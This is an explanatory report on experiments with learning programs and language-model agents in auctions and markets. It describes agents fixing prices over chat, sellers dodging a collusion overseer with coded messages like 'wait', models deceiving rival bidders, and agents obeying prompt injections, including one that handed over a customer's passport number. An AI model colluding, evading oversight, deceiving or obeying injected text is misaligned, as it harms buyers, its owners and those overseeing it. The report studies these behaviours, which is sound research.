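In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) ran this kind of auction between two simple learning programs called Q-learners. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of what each possible bid earns in the long run. It usually makes the bid with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the estimate for the bid it made. It doesn't store what its rival did last time, so it can't follow a rule such as "bid the full value after Ben outbids me".

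Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 experiments, each with two programs bidding against each other in a million auctions. The item was worth 1 to both programs, and they could bid in steps of 0.05. Under second-price rules, the programs ended up bidding the competitive amount. Under first-price rules, they settled on an average bid of 0.24, which gives each program an average profit of about 0.38 per auction, compared with 0.025 if both bid 0.95.

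In theory, patient bidders can keep prices low in either format, so the difference must come from how the programs learn. Suppose both bid 0.20 and one of them starts bidding more. Under first-price rules, it pays its own bid, so it learns to win by as little as possible and settles at 0.25. Its rival, now losing, tries other bids, and because both are still bidding low, they can easily end up at the same low bid again. Under second-price rules, the winner pays its rival's bid, so winning with 0.80 costs no more than winning with 0.25, and the winner has no reason to lower its bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation against three others in further simulations and found that it was the main reason.

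They also tested telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. Google began giving its buyers this information in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions to first-price rules. With it, a program can update its estimates for every possible bid after each auction. Suppose a pair of bidders has moved up from 0.30 to 0.40. A program that learns only from its own bids still has a high estimate for 0.30, so it tries that bid again. A program with the added feedback can calculate that 0.30 would have earned nothing, so it stops trying it. With this feedback, first-price bids rose to the competitive level. Adding a third bidder also raised prices, but it didn't eliminate the low-bid outcome.

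### GPT-4 in nearly the same auction

Q-learners need far more practice than a company could give them in a live market, while a language model can start bidding right away. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two copies of GPT-4 (June 2023 version) into nearly the same first-price auction in March 2024.

The item was worth v to both agents, where v was 1, 3.2 or 10. Each run lasted 300 auctions. Before every bid, an agent saw its value, notes it had written to itself, and a record of the last 100 auctions. For each auction, the record showed the agent's bid, whether it won, and either the winning bid (if it lost) or the lowest bid that would still have won (if it won). The agents couldn't message each other.

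Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore many strategies. They differed in one clause, which was a reminder either that "lower bids will lead to lower payments and thus higher profits" when the agent wins, or that "higher bids will make you more likely to win the auction." Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 12 times, four times for each value.

| | "Lower payments" prompt | "More likely to win" prompt |
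|---|---|---|
| Average profit per bidder | 0.115v | 0.006v |
| Share of the most they could earn (0.5v each) | 23% | 1% |
| Average price the seller received | 0.77v | 0.99v |

The last two rows follow from the first, because whatever the bidders don't keep goes to the seller. Under the first prompt, the pair captured a little under a quarter of the available profit, which was statistically significant but far from the 0.24 at which the Q-learners settled. The agents bid low even though they had the feedback that made Q-learners competitive. Under the second prompt, they bid about their full value and earned almost nothing, a poor result for bidders pursuing long-run profit.

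### Several explanations for the same low price

The agents may have kept their bids low because they expected outbidding to start a bidding war. Fish and colleagues found some evidence of a similar fear in their main experiment, where GPT-4 agents set prices as competing sellers. They went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes, and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup, the gap between the cost and the price that a single owner of both firms would set. But the phrase "price war" or "pricing war" appeared in only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, and Fish and colleagues report no such test for the auctions.

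Slow learning could also produce low bids. Suppose both agents start at half their value and raise their bids by one cent per auction. When the item is worth 1, they bid their full value after 50 auctions, but when it is worth 10, they bid only 8 after 300. Slow learners would therefore bid a smaller share of their value when the item is worth 10. Fish and colleagues report averages that pool all three values, but comparing bids across the values would be an easy check.

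In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) ran a similar check on models that set prices. Multiplying every amount of money by ten shouldn't change how a seller's price compares with the competitive and monopoly prices, but it did in six of seven cases with downloadable models. These models were therefore partly reacting to the size of the numbers.

A simpler possibility is that GPT-4 did what the clause seemed to recommend. The clause was the only difference between the two sets of runs, so it must have caused the gap between them. Wording also mattered in the pricing experiment, where GPT-4 sellers charged less when their prompt mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. But the prompt may work by encouraging coordination, in which case both explanations would be partly right. An agent with the prompt that produced higher prices charged less against a rival with the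 other prompt than against a copy of itself, which it wouldn't have done if it were only following its own prompt.

Finally, the low bids may be ordinary shading. GPT-4o, a later model, bid 82% of its value on average in Zhu and colleagues' first-price auctions, which had no next round. Fish and colleagues say they told each agent its own value but not its rival's, so some shading was reasonable at first. After a few auctions, though, each agent could have seen from the record that its rival's bids were easy to beat.

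### Criteria from electricity markets

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, faced the same problem with simulated power generators. The generators were trained programs, not language models, that bid to supply electricity and were paid more when prices were high. High prices don't prove coordination, because a generator can also charge more when a crowded power line keeps its competitors out. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore looked for three signs of tacit coordination.

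1. When one bidder breaks away to maximise its immediate profit, the others compete harder for a while, which reduces that bidder's profit, and then return to their earlier bids.
2. The pattern weakens when the bidders have little memory and care only about immediate profit.
3. Breaking away pays at first but leaves the bidder worse off once the others have responded.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained the programs in 18 simulated markets and tested three of the markets that had high prices. Two showed all three signs, though the second sign was only partly there. The third showed none, although its prices were well above the competitive level. They attribute those prices to the grid. They had expected short-sighted programs to bid more competitively, but the punishment disappeared without a consistent fall in bids.

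The criteria need some adapting for Ana and Ben's auction. The third doesn't help, because any shared bid clearly below 10 would meet it. Outbidding the other by a cent nearly doubles a bidder's profit, but if both keep doing it, their bids rise to near 10 and they earn almost nothing, whatever had kept the bids low.

Punishment is also harder to recognise than in a market with posted prices. Suppose both have been bidding 6 and Ben jumps to 7. If Ana expects him to bid 7 again, her best bid for next week is 7.01, even if she doesn't mean to punish him. To punish him, she would have to go further and bid close to 10, or keep bidding high after he has gone back to 6.

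Another useful test is to have the agent play against a program that never changes its bid, because such a program can't coordinate with anyone. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a bidder who values the item at 10 and has been bidding about 6.

| Test | Coordination | Slow learning | Following the "lower payments" clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival bids 7 once, then 6 again | bids near 10 for a while, then 6 | moves up slightly, if at all | hardly changes |
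| Only the current auction's profit counts | soon bids close to 10 | stays low for a long time | stays low |
| The rival is a program that always bids 9 | soon bids 9.01 | takes many auctions to reach 9.01 | stays low and keeps losing |

Agents that shade their bids out of habit would behave much like agents following the clause, except that their bids would stay low after the researcher removed the clause. Fish and colleagues could run all of these tests easily, since they can restart a run from any point with one thing changed.

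### GPT-5.2 as a price setter

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated part of their pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. In each of 21 runs, two agents set prices for similar products over 300 rounds, with the prompt that had led GPT-4 to the higher prices. The average price was 1.79 and the median was 1.72, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. The average profit was 27.19, between the competitive profit of 22.29 and the monopoly profit of 33.75. The average price was therefore about 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and the average profit about 40%.

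This tests price setting, not bidding, and the incentive to stop cooperating is much stronger in an auction. A seller who undercuts its rival by a cent gains only a few customers, because the products differ slightly, while a bidder who outbids its rival by a cent wins the whole item.

Tran and Yu applied the punishment test to GPT-5.2 in the same pricing game, over eight runs of 100 rounds. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one round, and compared the other seller's next price with its price in the unchanged market. GPT-5.2 matched the full cut, whereas a seller maximising its immediate profit would have matched only 37% of it. GPT-5.2 had also written this rule in its notes: "If competitor cuts price vs last round: match the cut immediately next round."

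When Tran and Yu changed the objective so that only the current round's profit counted, GPT-5.2 priced at the competitive level and followed 45% of a price cut, close to what a short-sighted seller would do. When they restarted one of the high-price runs with this objective and the same notes, GPT-5.2 followed only 40%, even though the notes still contained the matching rule. It seems to match price cuts for the sake of future profit.

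This is the strongest evidence that a recent language model can enforce high prices without talking, but doing so didn't reliably lead to high profits. Only two of the eight runs settled at prices like a cartel's. One settled far above the monopoly price, where both sellers earned less than under competition, and two were still falling when the run ended. The average profit was 1.14 times the competitive level, a difference that could be due to chance. A seller that cut its price lost about half a round's competitive profit on average, which could also be due to chance.

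GPT-4's high prices seem to depend less on looking ahead. When Fish and colleagues told it that profit received sooner is better than profit received later, the average price only fell from 1.689 to 1.685. That instruction is much milder than telling the model to ignore the future, so the two models' results aren't directly comparable.

Tran and Yu also found that some weaker evidence for punishment doesn't hold up. Fish and colleagues had shown that a GPT-4 seller's price tends to follow its rival's previous price. The downloadable model gpt-oss-20b did this twice as strongly when it was told that only the current round counted, so the tendency can't be a sign of punishment. In a separate experiment, Tran and Yu trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals. Two of the resulting pairs charged the same high prices and earned nearly the same profits. Sellers in one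 pair matched a 10% price cut, but sellers in the other ignored it, so undercutting them would have been profitable.

Another test used a fixed rival that always charged the monopoly price, to check whether a model understands the market at all. The most profitable reply was a price of 1.66, which gpt-oss-20b found. Qwen3-32B earned only 68% of the possible profit and in many runs copied its rival's price. If two copies of Qwen3-32B both charged a high price, that would therefore be weak evidence of coordination.

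The newest model tested in this pricing game is GPT-6-Luna. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports a pilot that used Fish and colleagues' prompts, but the pilot couldn't distinguish lasting collusion from inertia because even new agents didn't price competitively. The prompt names a price ceiling, which may have pulled prices up in the sellers' favour. In an auction, a similar effect would hurt the bidders, because the number in a bidder's prompt is its own value, which would pull its bids up. High prices in the pricing game therefore don't imply low bids in an auction.

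### More bidders, and different ones

*Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* comes closest to a second auction test. It tested several language models in repeated Dutch auctions without communication, where a platform posts payouts and the bidders gain from high prices. Prices were above the competitive level with few bidders and returned to it as the number grew. That fits the patience threshold in the table of arrangements, which rises from 0.50 with two bidders to 0.90 with ten. But competition also raised prices among the Q-learners, which had no threats to carry out, so the effect of the number of bidders doesn't distinguish coordination from slow learning.

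Coordination should also be harder when bidders' values change between rounds, because a low bid may mean only that the rival has little use for the item this time. In Shah and colleagues' 15-round test of GPT-4o, values changed every round, and the first-price bids showed no sign of drifting towards low prices.

Most of these experiments pair copies of one model, while competing companies may use different ones. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that identical, patient sellers kept prices above the competitive level, and that differences between sellers generally weakened this effect. Differences in model size could strengthen it, with a larger model setting a high price and a smaller one following.

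The right remedy for low bids depends on their cause. Publishing the winning bid made the Q-learners competitive because they could see what a higher bid would have earned. But when bidders keep prices low by punishing each other, the same information makes it easier for them to spot who bid higher. An auctioneer who doesn't know which kind of bidder it faces would have to run auctions with and without publishing the winning bid and compare the prices.

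## What do they do when they can talk to each other?

Many agents offer to fix prices. In experiments from 2025, sellers run by language models used an optional chat channel to agree on minimum prices and take turns winning, although nobody had told them to. It is much less clear that talking increased their earnings. In the most fully documented experiment, sellers who could chat got slightly higher prices, though the difference may be due to chance, and they earned less in total because they sold less.

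In 2024, GPT-4 bid low against a copy of itself without exchanging any messages. The experiments in this section let rivals communicate, so they can agree openly.

### Markets where both sides name a price

The main experiments use a double auction, in which buyers post bids and sellers post asks, and a trade can happen when a bid is at least as high as an ask. Stock exchanges and wholesale electricity markets work this way.

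Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each want one crate and value it at 40, 30 and 20. Three sellers each have one crate, at a cost of 15, 25 and 35. At any price between 25 and 30, two buyers want to buy and two sellers want to sell, so this is the competitive price range. The two trades create a gain of (40 + 30) − (15 + 25) = 30, and no other set of trades creates more. A market's efficiency is the share of this possible gain that the traders achieve.

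If the two cheaper sellers agree to sell at 38, only Ana buys. The seller with a cost of 15 makes a profit of 23, more than the 15 that both sellers would make together at 27.50. But Ben no longer trades, so the total gain falls to 25. The other seller sells nothing, so it has no reason to keep to the agreement unless the two share the profit or take turns selling.

In a discriminatory-price auction, each trader trades at the price it named. If a seller has two crates and the bids are 36, 28 and 18, the winners pay 36 and 28. This is a first-price auction for several identical items, so bidders have the same reason to shade their bids. Both experiments below instead used a price halfway between the matched bid and ask, so a seller who asks a dollar more gets 50 cents more, provided it still trades.

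### Five sellers with a private channel

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Kushal Agrawal, Verona Teo and colleagues had five buyers and five sellers trade metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $100 to every buyer and cost every seller $80. The traders were copies of GPT-4.1 (April 2025), except where noted below.

In each round, a seller reviewed past trades, wrote a plan, and posted an ask for one lot. It could also send one message to all the other sellers, who read it in the next round. A program then matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. Agrawal and colleagues started every session with random bids between $80 and $85 and random asks between $95 and $100, so that one odd opening price would not steer the whole session.

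They varied three things:

- Whether sellers could chat, with ten sessions each way.
- Which model ran the sellers: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), or three of the former and two of the latter.
- What pressure the sellers were under. Some got a message from their chief executive, warning that management tracked the average price of their trades and would decommission sellers without healthy margins. Others learned that an overseer was reading their messages and that colluding would cost them their trading licence.

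Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, read each seller's notes, but not its messages, in every round and scored them from 1 (little or no coordination) to 4 (very high coordination). Sellers with chat scored higher than sellers without it, and GPT-4.1 scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The chief executive's message produced very high scores from the start, while the overseer lowered scores.

The effect on prices and profits is smaller. The last column below is an estimate, the sellers' profit divided by the average profit per lot.

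| Sellers | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | $87.71 | $613 | about 79 |
| Chat | $90.52 | $451 | about 43 |
| Chat, mixed buyers, GPT-4.1 sellers | $91.44 | $603 | about 53 |
| Chat, mixed buyers, both models as sellers | $89.37 | $638 | about 68 |
| Chat, mixed buyers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers | $88.63 | $536 | about 62 |
| Chat and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | about 58 |
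| Chat and chief executive's message | $96.26 | $378 | about 23 |
| Chat, overseer and message | $96.16 | $450 | about 28 |

Agrawal and colleagues report no efficiency figures, but every lot sold creates a gain of $20 at any price, so the share of lots sold equals the market's efficiency. That share was about 53% without chat and 29% with it. If all 150 lots had sold at $90, the sellers would have made $1,500, more than twice what any group earned. Part of the shortfall comes from the buyers' and sellers' opening prices, which were at least $10 apart, so nobody could trade until buyers bid more or sellers asked for less.

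By the same estimate, chat cut the buyers' total profit from about $980 to $410, a much bigger loss than the sellers'. But sessions varied a great deal, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap for both profit and price. The price interval is $86.18 to $89.69 without chat and $88.06 to $92.87 with it. Chat did affect the asks, though a seller earns nothing from a high ask unless a buyer accepts it. Asks with chat stayed above $90 on average and moved closer together, while asks without chat were no longer above $90 after the first ten rounds.

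Only the chief executive's message clearly raised trade prices above $90, and it would have done so even without a cartel. A seller earns $17 by selling one lot at $97 and $300 by selling thirty at $90, but the single sale looks better to a manager who tracks the average price. Still, the sellers described their actions as a joint effort, and one wrote of "coalition discipline" in its notes.

The overseer brought prices down to $86.24, clearly below what unsupervised sellers with chat charged. When it caught the sellers colluding, it limited their messages to five characters. Some still tried to coordinate with messages such as "wait" or a downward arrow. When sellers faced both the overseer and the chief executive's message, prices stayed at about $96, so the threat of being decommissioned outweighed the threat of losing a licence.

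### Ninety dollars is a weak yardstick

In the market Agrawal and colleagues study, any price between the sellers' cost of $80 and the buyers' value of $100 is competitive, because at any such price all five buyers want one lot and all five sellers want to sell one. They use the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. In Ana's market, a price of 38 leaves a seller with an unsold crate and a reason to undercut. In Agrawal's market, a seller who can already sell its one lot at $96 gains nothing by asking less. The average price therefore mostly measures how the two sides split the $20 between cost and value.

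In October 2026, Cahyono reran the market using GPT-6-Luna, with chat and the chief executive's message. Only one of the five sessions traded above $92, at $97.13. The other four traded between $86.68 and $90.50, although the same pressure had produced an average of $96.26 with GPT-4.1. Five sessions are too few to conclude that the newer model is less collusive, but they don't support the idea that pressure reliably raises prices.

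In every session, all five sellers asked the same price in each round, which looks like an agreement. Cahyono then continued the sessions for ten more rounds under different conditions, one of which removed the pressure and wiped the sellers' memory and chat. The price stayed the same under every condition. Sellers with no memory of any deal read the public record of trades and matched the last price.

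Models that can't communicate can also trade above the competitive price in a market where that price is well defined. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) copied a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith. Its 11 buyers and 11 sellers could not send messages. Their values and costs ranged from $0.75 to $3.25, so the competitive outcome was six trades at $2.00. The table shows each model's averages over ten runs for the fifth and last round.

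| Traders | Average price | Trades | Typical distance from $2.00 | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | $2.03 | 6 | 3.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $2.13 | 6.2 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.24 | 4.1 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.82 | 3.5 | 15.6% | 67% |

With no chance to conspire, Gemini 3.1 Pro's prices were 12% above the competitive level, while GPT-5.4's were 9% below it. GPT-5.4 traders kept improving on the best price by one cent, and many rounds ended before buyers and sellers had closed the gap between them. Agrawal and colleagues count one-cent cuts as a possible signal of tacit coordination between sellers. In the newer experiment, however, both buyers and sellers moved by a cent at a time, apparently to stay just ahead of their rivals while giving away as little as possible. Struski and colleagues therefore warn against treating high prices or one-cent moves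 as proof of collusion, because models that aren't colluding may also miss the competitive price.

### Price floors over chat

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post by Lech Mazur on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes games in which three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds. Each agent's only stated goal was to "maximize cumulative profit across the whole trading session." Traders submitted sealed prices and saw past trades but not their rivals' current prices. Buyers and sellers could send private messages, through a channel that Mazur's prompt compared to WhatsApp, or stay silent.

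Sellers used the channel to set price floors, tell one another what to ask, and divide the wins among themselves. Grok 4 proposed asks of 67, 68 and 68 for the three sellers. GPT-4o arranged for one seller to win by asking 70 while the other asked 71, and for the two to swap roles in the next round. Claude Sonnet 4 told its partners, "We've pushed clearing prices from 66 to 83."

The model o3 then read the logs and scored the players' conduct for illegality out of 10. The table shows how often each model received a score of 7 or more.

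| Developer | Share of games scored 7 or more |
|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4 (July 2025) 75%, Grok 3 Mini Beta 30%, Grok 3 Beta 19% |
| DeepSeek | R1 (May 2025) 71%, V3 (March 2025) 26% |
| OpenAI | o4-mini 62%, o3 51%, GPT-4o (March 2025) 23% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 235B 57% |
| Mistral | Medium 3 47% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro 39% |
| Anthropic, both without reasoning | Claude Opus 4 36%, Claude Sonnet 4 32% |

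These models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about those now on sale. Mazur doesn't state how many games each percentage is based on, so small gaps between models may be due to chance. The ranking also depends on which models played together. In one game, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both proposed asks to their fellow sellers, and each scored 10. A model that would never have started a cartel may have scored high because another seller started one.

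The post also doesn't compare these prices with prices in games without chat. Buyers' bids may have risen anyway, so Claude Sonnet 4's boast is no evidence that the messages caused the rise from 66 to 83. The messages do show that these models will propose price fixing without being asked.

### One model as judge of another

The model o3 was both a player and the scorer, and it gave itself a high score in 51% of its games. Because o3 was judging itself, the score could be too high or too low, but the examples in the post show a more basic problem with the judging.

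In one game, o3 gave Qwen3 235B a 10 and Grok 3 Beta a 9, quoting the same message for both: "Coordinate: I'll ask 70, you bid 70." Only a seller would write "I'll ask 70", and o3 described Grok 3 Beta as dealing with a seller, so o3 probably based Grok 3 Beta's score on a message that Grok 3 Beta had received rather than written. In another game, o3 accused DeepSeek V3 of a secret deal with "another seller", but the message asked the other party to set a bid, which only a buyer does.

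Deals like these also make it unclear what the score measures. In a version where traders couldn't message others on their own side, DeepSeek R1, as a seller, told a buyer "Bid 50. I set ask 14. Trade at 32." If the program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, as in Agrawal and colleagues' market, both traders get matched ahead of their rivals and trade at the price they agreed on. This shuts out rivals and defeats the purpose of sealed prices, but a buyer and a seller agreeing on a price is also ordinary bargaining, and a rival seller could have offered the buyer a better deal. o3 gave that exchange a 10, the same score it gave to sellers who fixed prices against buyers. The percentages in the table therefore include private bargains as well as cartels, so they aren't cartel rates.

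Agrawal and colleagues checked their judge more carefully. They had GPT-4.1-mini score 500 randomly chosen rounds ten times each, and its scores agreed almost perfectly, at 0.948 where 1 is complete agreement. The scores could still be consistently wrong, because the instructions defined coordination to include implicit strategies that a seller merely considered. A seller who planned to hold its price and wait for buyers could plausibly score high.

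Hiding the messages from the judge may not stop chat from affecting its scores for intent, because sellers wrote about the messages in their notes, where the judge could see phrases such as "seller unity". A seller without chat had less reason to write such phrases, so it could score lower even if it set the same prices. Human readers who didn't know which sessions had chat could check a sample of the scores.

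### Is a chat channel a hint?

Neither experiment told the models to collude, but Agrawal and colleagues expected capable models to read the channel as an "implicit nudge" to do so. Their prompt gave the models good reason to read it that way. Only sellers had the channel, every recipient was a competitor, and according to the prompt, the others would receive each message "before they place their asks." A seller told to maximise profit would have had little use for the channel except to collude.

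Mazur's channel was less suggestive of collusion, because sellers could also use it to bargain with buyers. But the prompt described the agent as "solely" an execution algorithm and put risk checks outside its job. A model could take this to mean someone else was responsible for keeping the trades legal.

Agents that can talk to each other don't always collude. In *Colosseum* (2026), which audits groups of agents meant to cooperate, agents given only the shared goal wrote mostly harmless messages. Agents whose prompts urged a subgroup to put its own interests first showed clearer signs of collusion. According to Cahyono, the same project found that a private channel let some agents form coalitions at the team's expense. Collusion seems to depend on who is left out of the conversation and what the agents stand to gain.

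An experiment could test this directly by keeping the profit goal and changing only the channel. Sellers could get a channel for arranging deliveries, or one that buyers can also read. If they still proposed price floors, the private channel would not be the cause. Mazur suggests adding a firm rule against coordinating prices, to see whether agents obey it or look for loopholes. The overseer experiment comes closest to that so far, and its sellers coordinated less but did not stop.

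Even if the agents collude only because they take the chance to talk as a hint that they should, the behaviour could still do harm. Companies will connect their agents to email and messaging for ordinary reasons, and an agent that fixes prices whenever it can contact a competitor could break competition law on its owner's behalf.

### Feigned disinterest at an art auction

Models can also use talk to mislead rivals instead of recruiting them. *Do Language Models Deceive?*, from a 2026 ICLR workshop, had several frontier models compete in art auctions. It reports that they deceived in 44% of competitive interactions without being told to. Their tactics included feigned disinterest and strategic misdirection, and their public statements differed from their private reasoning.

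The models classified these tactics themselves, which makes the count hard to interpret. A model may call an ordinary attempt to keep its value secret "misdirection" because that is how people write about auctions, or it may mislead a rival without labelling the tactic as misdirection. The study's abstract doesn't define "competitive interaction" or give the number of interactions, so it's unclear what the 44% is a share of.

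Whether such a lie helps the bidder depends on the auction format. Suppose Ana tells Ben that she doesn't care for the painting, then bids her full 40. In a second-price auction with private values, a truthful Ben bids 30 whatever she says, so she gains nothing. In a first-price auction, he may bid further below his value because he expects a weak rival. If the painting has a resale value that both must estimate, her lack of interest may also lead him to lower his estimate. The models in the study could probably be influenced this way, since they relied heavily on documents. They recognised masterpieces by sight but valued them at almost nothing without a record of their origin, and at many times more with one.

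Other researchers judge deception by what an agent does. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, also from 2026, an agent deceives if it publicly announces a move in a one-off game and then makes a different one. The paper then sorts the broken promises by whether they helped the agent and whether they helped the group. This rule doesn't require interpreting the agent's reasoning, but Ana's false disinterest wouldn't count as deception, because she never announced a bid.

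The 44% share at the art auctions is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 agents gather resources and talk freely, over 6,000 observations. They found deception in 21.65% of messages from competing agents and in 28.65% of messages from agents whose goals were fully aligned. If the same pattern holds in auctions, competition may explain little of the 44%. Running the same auctions with bidders who gain nothing from misleading each other would show how much of the deception is due to competition.

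## Can a seller or a rival exploit them?

Yes, and sellers have better opportunities to do so than rivals. In auction experiments, a seller's choice of information or wording has changed language models' bids. In other simulated markets, agents have obeyed instructions hidden in the other side's text and revealed the limits of what they would accept. Nobody seems to have tested how language models bid when the auctioneer cheats, though theorists have studied the problem and an experiment has tested it with people. Knowing a model's bidding habits helps a rival less than one might expect.

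### Predicting a rival's bids

In Zhu and colleagues' first-price auctions, GPT-4o bid 82% of its value on average. Suppose Ben knows that both his rivals bid this way. His best bid is still the equilibrium bid, two-thirds of his value, because that bid doesn't depend on the fraction k of their values that his rivals bid. But his profit does. If his value is v and his rivals' values are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to M, bidding two-thirds of v gives him

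expected profit = 4v³ ÷ (27k²M²)

Raising k from two-thirds to 0.82 multiplies Ben's earnings by (0.667 ÷ 0.82)², or 0.66, so he earns about a third less than he would against equilibrium bidders. The table shows this for a value of 30 and a maximum of 49.

| Rivals bid | Ben bids | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| two-thirds of value | 20.00 | 37.5% | 3.75 |
| 0.82 of value | 20.00 | 24.8% | 2.48 |
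| 0.82 of value | 24.60, as they would | 37.5% | 2.02 |
| 0.82 of value, and Ben sees their bids | a cent above the higher one, if that is below 30 | 55.7% | 5.57 |
| 0.43 of value | 20.00 | 90.1% | 9.01 |

In the second row, a bid of 19 or 21 would earn 2.46, slightly less than a bid of 20. Knowing that his rivals overbid helps Ben only by keeping him from doing the same. Most of what they overpay goes to the seller, who receives about 28.60 on average when Ben replies this way, compared with 24.50 when all three follow the equilibrium rule. The tests with ChatGPT and DeepSeek suggested that with common values, the equilibrium bid may not be the best reply to aggressive models.

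Ben earns much more against rivals who bid too low. The last row roughly models Llama 3 8B, whose first-price bids were mostly far below the equilibrium.

Ben also gains a lot if he can predict the exact bids in a particular auction. Against rivals who bid 0.82 of value, his expected profit in the table rises from 2.48 to 5.57. To predict the bids, he needs to know his rivals' values and how they turn those values into bids. Language models make the second part easier, because Ben can run the same model with the same prompt and see what it bids. GPT-5 mini's first-price bids were a cent away from the equilibrium on average, so anyone who learned its value could calculate its bid. None of these experiments let a bidder rehearse against a copy of its rival, so this is an inference from how the models behave.

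A truthful bidder in a second-price auction doesn't have this problem. Even if Ben knows that Ana will bid 40, he can't win the painting for less than 40.

### Choosing what the bidders know

In most of the auctions discussed so far, bidders knew their own values. In online advertising, the website selling the ad space may know more than the advertiser about the person who will see the ad, so it can choose what bidders learn about their own values.

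*InfoBid* (Yin, 2025) simulated second-price auctions with ten GPT-4o bidders. Only the seller knew the bidders' values, which were between 0 and 1. Each bidder got a message, estimated its value and then bid. Each version of the simulation ran for 100 rounds.

| The seller's message | What GPT-4o did |
|---|---|
| Your exact value | bid exactly that value |
| Nothing about your value | bid exactly its own estimate |
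| Your value is in the high tier | tended to bid below its estimate |
| Your value is in the low tier | tended to bid above its estimate |
| Your tier, and the average value in it | often took the average as its estimate and bid that |

A bidder that learns its rank among the bidders should update its estimate of its value and still bid that estimate. Yin attributes the errors to social comparison, meaning that bidders adjust when they learn where they stand. The bidders' stated plans didn't mention rivals' values or likely bids, so they offer little support for that explanation. One bidder estimated its value at 0.70, wrote that the best strategy is to bid one's true value, and then bid 0.66, the average of its tier.

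Revenue was highest when the seller grouped only the strongest bidders and told them their group's average. Suppose the two strongest bidders have values of 0.95 and 0.85. If they know their values, the price is 0.85 and the stronger one makes a profit of 0.10. If they know only that their group averages 0.90, both bid 0.90, and one wins at that price. The seller gains 0.05, and the winner makes nothing on average. Grouping too many bidders reduces revenue. If the group also includes bidders with values of 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55, the average and the price both fall to 0.75.

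The seller told no lies in this example, and both bidders followed the right strategy by bidding their best estimates. Truthful bidding therefore doesn't protect an agent whose estimate comes from the seller. An agent that works out its value from its owner's data is less vulnerable.

Yin tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The bidders also didn't know the seller's policy on what to reveal, so they couldn't take it into account. Newer models might do better with the tier messages, but the seller's profit from grouping the strongest bidders doesn't depend on bidders making mistakes. A seller can also mislead newer models by rewording the rules. For example, the "price to win" description misled Claude Sonnet 5.

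### Text written to sway an agent

A seller may include text in an item's description to influence agents that read it. The evidence on this comes from shopping and negotiation.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents search for a restaurant or a contractor, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. They then had a business add false material to its description. Some versions contained invented awards, invented customer reviews or warnings about food poisoning at competitors. Others contained a prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the agent. One was an order to always choose this restaurant. A stronger one was a false emergency notice that health inspectors had closed a named competitor.

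Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, though Gemini had some trouble with the emergency message. GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and a small Qwen3 model were vulnerable, and after prompt injections they often sent all their payments to the dishonest business.

Every model, including those that resisted false text well, strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time under some conditions. A rival could exploit this by answering faster, without lying. The customer loses money only when a later offer is better, but an agent that has already paid won't find out. In a sealed-bid auction, bids stay closed until the deadline, which removes the advantage of speed.

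Later open models remain vulnerable to injected instructions. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 downloadable models from 2025 and 2026 as agents negotiating refunds, bills and sales on a person's behalf. They followed an injected instruction in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained one, depending on the model. One message claimed that a compliance check required the customer's passport number and home address, and Gemma 4 12B supplied both. Injections raised the rate at which agents broke their duties to the customer by 16 percentage points, while false urgency and invented legal limits had almost no effect on it.

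Liu ran these models with extended reasoning off or at low effort, and didn't test the strongest commercial models. There is also older evidence that ordinary conversation can be enough to exploit a model. In *Negotiating with LLMS* (2023), people persuaded a language model acting as a seller to ignore its price limit by inventing flaws in the product.

According to *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an earlier project called ABxLab found that prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive phrases shifted AI shoppers' choices by large and predictable amounts. Auction catalogues contain similar material, so the same tactics may well raise bids, but these experiments didn't include auctions.

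### A seller who invents a bid

A seller can also ignore the rules. Suppose only Ben and Cleo bid for the painting in a sealed second-price auction, and they bid their true values, 30 and 20. Ben should pay 20, but the seller can charge him 29 by claiming that another bidder offered that much. Ben's profit falls from 10 to 1, and he can't detect the lie because an honest auction could have produced the same price.

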